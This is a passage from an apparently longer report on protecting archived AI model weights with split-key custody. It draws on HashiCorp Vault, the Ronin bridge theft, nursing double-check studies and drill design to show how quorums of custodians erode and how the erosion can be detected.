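Custodians still receive shares under automatic unsealing, by default five with a quorum of three, but HashiCorp calls these recovery keys. A quorum of custodians can use them to approve certain actions on a working server, such as creating a root token, which gives its holder full access, but cannot use them to decrypt the root key. HashiCorp warns that if the company permanently loses the cloud key, it cannot recover its data even from backups.

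| | Split unseal key | Automatic unsealing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed after a restart | Three custodians | Nobody |
| What a thief with a copy of the storage needs | Three shares | Use of the cloud key |
| What a quorum of shares can do | Open the stored data | Approve actions on a working server |
| Effect of losing the cloud key | None | Permanent loss of the data |

Recovery keys are easy to mistake for unseal keys. *Unseal using recovery keys after lost GCP KMS unseal key*, Geir's post to a user mailing list, describes how his team lost its key in Google's cloud. The team thought recovery keys were an alternative to the cloud key and entered a quorum of them, but unsealing failed after the last one. Switching an existing Vault server to automatic unsealing can cause the same confusion, because Vault turns the old unseal shares into recovery keys. The custodians keep the same shares, but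 those shares no longer open the stored data.

A weight archive has much less reason to make this switch, since nobody needs an old backup to start up unattended. The pressure is more likely to come from engineers who want to automate test restores, or from researchers tired of phoning three people for an old checkpoint. A developer that lets a program use the archive key at any time for either purpose is again relying on an approval rule in software, even if the custodians still hold their key shares.

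### Five of nine approvals at Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain network for the online game Axie Infinity, made by the company Sky Mavis. Its bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ronin and the Ethereum network. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, a withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the servers that approved transfers.

Ronin's *Back to Building*, the operator's account of the theft, says that Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. Attackers compromised one employee and moved through the company's systems to reach all four, but they still needed a fifth signature. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, had allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers used it to get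 Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server.

On 23 March 2022 the attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. Fortune (2022) valued the theft at around $622 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not notice the theft for six days. The FBI attributed it to Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea.

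Ronin's keys signed transactions and did not decrypt backups, so the attackers had to use them on a live network, where the missing money eventually gave them away. A thief who opens a weight archive takes nothing away from it. But the way the quorum shrank could happen to any set of custodians. Suppose that each independent holder, including Sky Mavis as a whole, has a 5% chance per year of compromise:

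| Who controls the nine keys | Yearly chance that a thief gets five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine independent holders | 0.003% |
| One company with four keys and five others with one each | 1.1% |
| The same company, with permission to use a fifth | 5% |

On these numbers, putting four keys in one company made theft about 340 times more likely, and the forgotten permission then multiplied that risk by a little over four. Withdrawing the permission on time might have stopped this attack, but the bridge would still have been much weaker than one that required five of nine independently held keys.

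Ronin responded by adding validators. It had 11 when it published its account, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Extra validators help only if different people control them. Even a large quorum with frequent key changes can fail. In *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, White reports a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange system that split its signing key into 150 shares, with any 100 enough to sign, and changed the key every three days. Chainflip said it knew how the key had been exposed but had not published the explanation, so outsiders could not tell whether the thief had collected 100 shares or bypassed that requirement.

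An archive that uses threshold decryption could closely repeat the Axie DAO mistake. During a week of outages, a custodian might set a device to answer the developer's requests automatically, then forget to change it back. A thief inside the developer's network would then need two more custodians instead of three. A share kept on paper in a safe avoids this risk because it can't answer requests automatically.

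### Why safeguards erode

Several cryptocurrency companies set up quorums and then kept the keys together. OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* describes a leaked consultants' report on the exchange Bitfinex, which required two of three security keys for any major operation. The consultants found two of the three on one device. Bitfinex calls OCCRP's assertions factually incorrect. At FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022, managers rarely required several keys, and when they did, they stored all three keys in one place, according to CoinGeek's account of a report by the company's bankruptcy administrators. Many employees could open a shared store or password vault, take certain keys and move the assets on their own, according to the same report, quoted in TechTarget's *FTX bankruptcy filing highlights security failures*.

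The same mistake can lock out the owners. Multichain, another cryptocurrency bridge, divided its key among several servers. *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (Crowdfund Insider, 2023) quotes the team as saying that all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. After police took him from his home, nobody else on the team could log in.

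These cases became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is. No known survey or audit measures how often custodians of split keys pool their shares. *BlockSci* (2017), a study of blockchain records, found that about 13% of all bitcoins were held at addresses that can require several keys. It also found patterns of use that substantially reduce the security benefit, but blockchain records don't show whether the keys are stored together.

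Hospitals have better measurements of how people follow a two-person rule in daily use. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on observers who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. Nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete for 6.5% of these, and checked independently for only 1.0%. For the other 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

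A custodian who receives a message saying "routine test, please approve" is in much the same position as the second nurse. If three custodians all trust that message, the log will show three approvals, but they will have made only one check between them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses neglected double-checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Archive custodians act too rarely for interruptions or workload to matter much, but after years without an attack they could easily come to believe that the risk is low. Reminders, training and barcode tracking improved adherence in some studies, though the evidence was limited and inconsistent. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*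 (2026), a randomised simulation, found that even independent double-checking did not help early-career nurses catch errors, though it did help experienced nurses. The trial's conclusions also include a warning about social loafing, in which people make less effort because someone else shares the task.

Sociologists have described similar erosion in organisations that take safety seriously. Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, wrote of the "normalization of deviance", in which each departure from the rules that ends without an accident makes the next one seem acceptable. Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, used the term "practical drift" for the slow movement of local habits away from written procedure. An archive is especially prone to this because a custodian who copies a share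 into a password manager saves a trip to the bank, and nothing bad happens for years.

### Finding a quorum that has shrunk

A developer can check directly for the most likely weaknesses. The middle column below shows how many people a thief would need to compromise to open a 3-of-5 archive.

| What has gone wrong | People a thief must compromise | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians keep their shares in one password manager | 1 | Search the manager for a label that appears on every share |
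| One person holds two shares | 2 | Have all five custodians prove their shares on one video call |
| Somebody keeps a whole key for emergencies | 1 | Ask staff what they would do if three custodians died |
| A test restore left a readable copy | 1 | Search storage for files that match the weights |
| Emergency access never expired | 1 or 2, depending on the access | Try the old access and confirm that it fails |

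One person often holds all the shares at first. Unless the person setting up Vault supplies a public key for each custodian, Vault gives them all five shares in readable form, and email or chat may be the easiest way to pass them on. HashiCorp recommends encrypting each share to its holder. If every share also begins with the same distinctive label, the developer can scan mailboxes, chat logs and shared drives every night for misplaced shares. The label would also help an intruder find shares, but the developer can search first. A scan doesn't cover a custodian's private vault, so someone also has to ask custodians what they keep there.

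One person usually ends up with two shares when a departing custodian hands theirs to a colleague for the time being. Under the earlier 5% assumptions, this raises the yearly chance of theft from 0.12% to 0.73%, and the chance of a lockout by the same amount. C4's *CCSS Details v9.0*, a security standard for cryptocurrency, has three levels, and all of them require checklists for everyone who takes on or leaves a key-holding role. The standard requires storage in different locations from the middle level up, but separate holders only at the highest. An archive should require separate holders from the start, because two safes give little protection if one person can open both.

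Distrust's design limits the damage by tying each share to a person and a place. A smart card kept at a guarded location unlocks the share, and the custodian's own card unlocks the passphrase for the location's card. Someone with two custodians' cards would still have to get into two guarded places. Distrust also assumes that at least one insider is always compromised. If so, a thief starts with one share of a 3-of-5 key and needs only one other custodian who holds two shares to reach the quorum.

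A spare whole key is the hardest weakness to find, because no search can prove that a copy doesn't exist. The question in the table is an indirect test for one. If three custodians died, the developer should lose the archive, so a developer who is confident of opening it anyway probably has another key. As after a reconstruction, the remedy is to create a new archive key, this time in front of witnesses.

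Readable copies left behind after a restore are the untracked copies that developers should search for under RAND's SL2. The developer can record the size and checksum of the readable weights when making the backup, then look for matching files after each restore. This check misses a copy that someone has split up or quantised, so an auditor should also account for every drive in the recovery machine. Distrust suggests the more drastic alternative of choosing an ordinary laptop at random just before the ceremony, removing its wireless hardware and destroying the laptop afterwards. That is affordable for handling keys but less practical for restoring a large model onto many servers.

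Temporary access should end on a date that the system enforces, and someone should try to use it the next day to confirm that it no longer works. Sky Mavis could have learned from a single test request in January 2022 that Axie DAO's validator still accepted its transactions, weeks before the attackers found out. Someone other than the custodians should run these checks, since people are poor at spotting shortcuts they took themselves.

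### Practising without opening the weights

Drills reveal lost shares and forgotten steps, but each drill on the real archive puts the weights at risk. HashiCorp recommends quarterly unsealing drills for Vault, where they add little risk because the working server holds the root key anyway. Suppose that each full test restore of an archive gives a thief a 0.5% chance of getting the weights. Four restores a year would then give a 2.0% chance, ten times the 0.2% assumed earlier for a backup with a split key, and ten years of them would give an 18% chance.

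Most of what a restore tests can be tested separately:

| Test | Faults it can find | What a compromised test machine could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new backup back before deleting its data key | Bad encryption or copying | Nothing that the machine doesn't already hold |
| Recalculate the encrypted file's checksum | Later damage in storage | Nothing |
| Open a dummy archive that has its own key | Absent custodians, forgotten steps, broken software | The dummy |
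| Open one worthless data key with the real shares | Lost or incorrect shares | The worthless key, or the archive key if the custodians reconstruct it |
| Restore the whole model | Missing files and anything the other tests overlooked | The weights |

The custodians can test their real shares the way they test new ones after a refresh, by using threshold decryption to unlock a dummy data key, so that no model's data key appears on the machine. They should take turns so that the tests cover every share. HashiCorp's *operator rekey* describes Vault's optional verification step for newly replaced shares.

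Custodians with paper shares should practise with a dummy archive and a separate set of shares, because this test would require them to reconstruct the archive key. Checksums alone leave some doubt about whether the real shares will work together, which is one reason to prefer threshold decryption for an archive of many models.

A full restore is most useful when a model first enters the archive. The served copy still exists then, so the developer can correct a bad backup, and one more readable copy for a few hours adds relatively little risk. The developer might then repeat it only every five years, or when changing its storage system. Under the same assumption, two restores in ten years would add about 1.0% to the risk of theft, instead of 18%.

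Drills should sometimes include a request that the custodians ought to refuse, for example one with the fingerprint of the wrong recovery machine. The custodians should know that such requests will come, but not when. If all three approve such a request, a thief could have sent the same one and received the weights.
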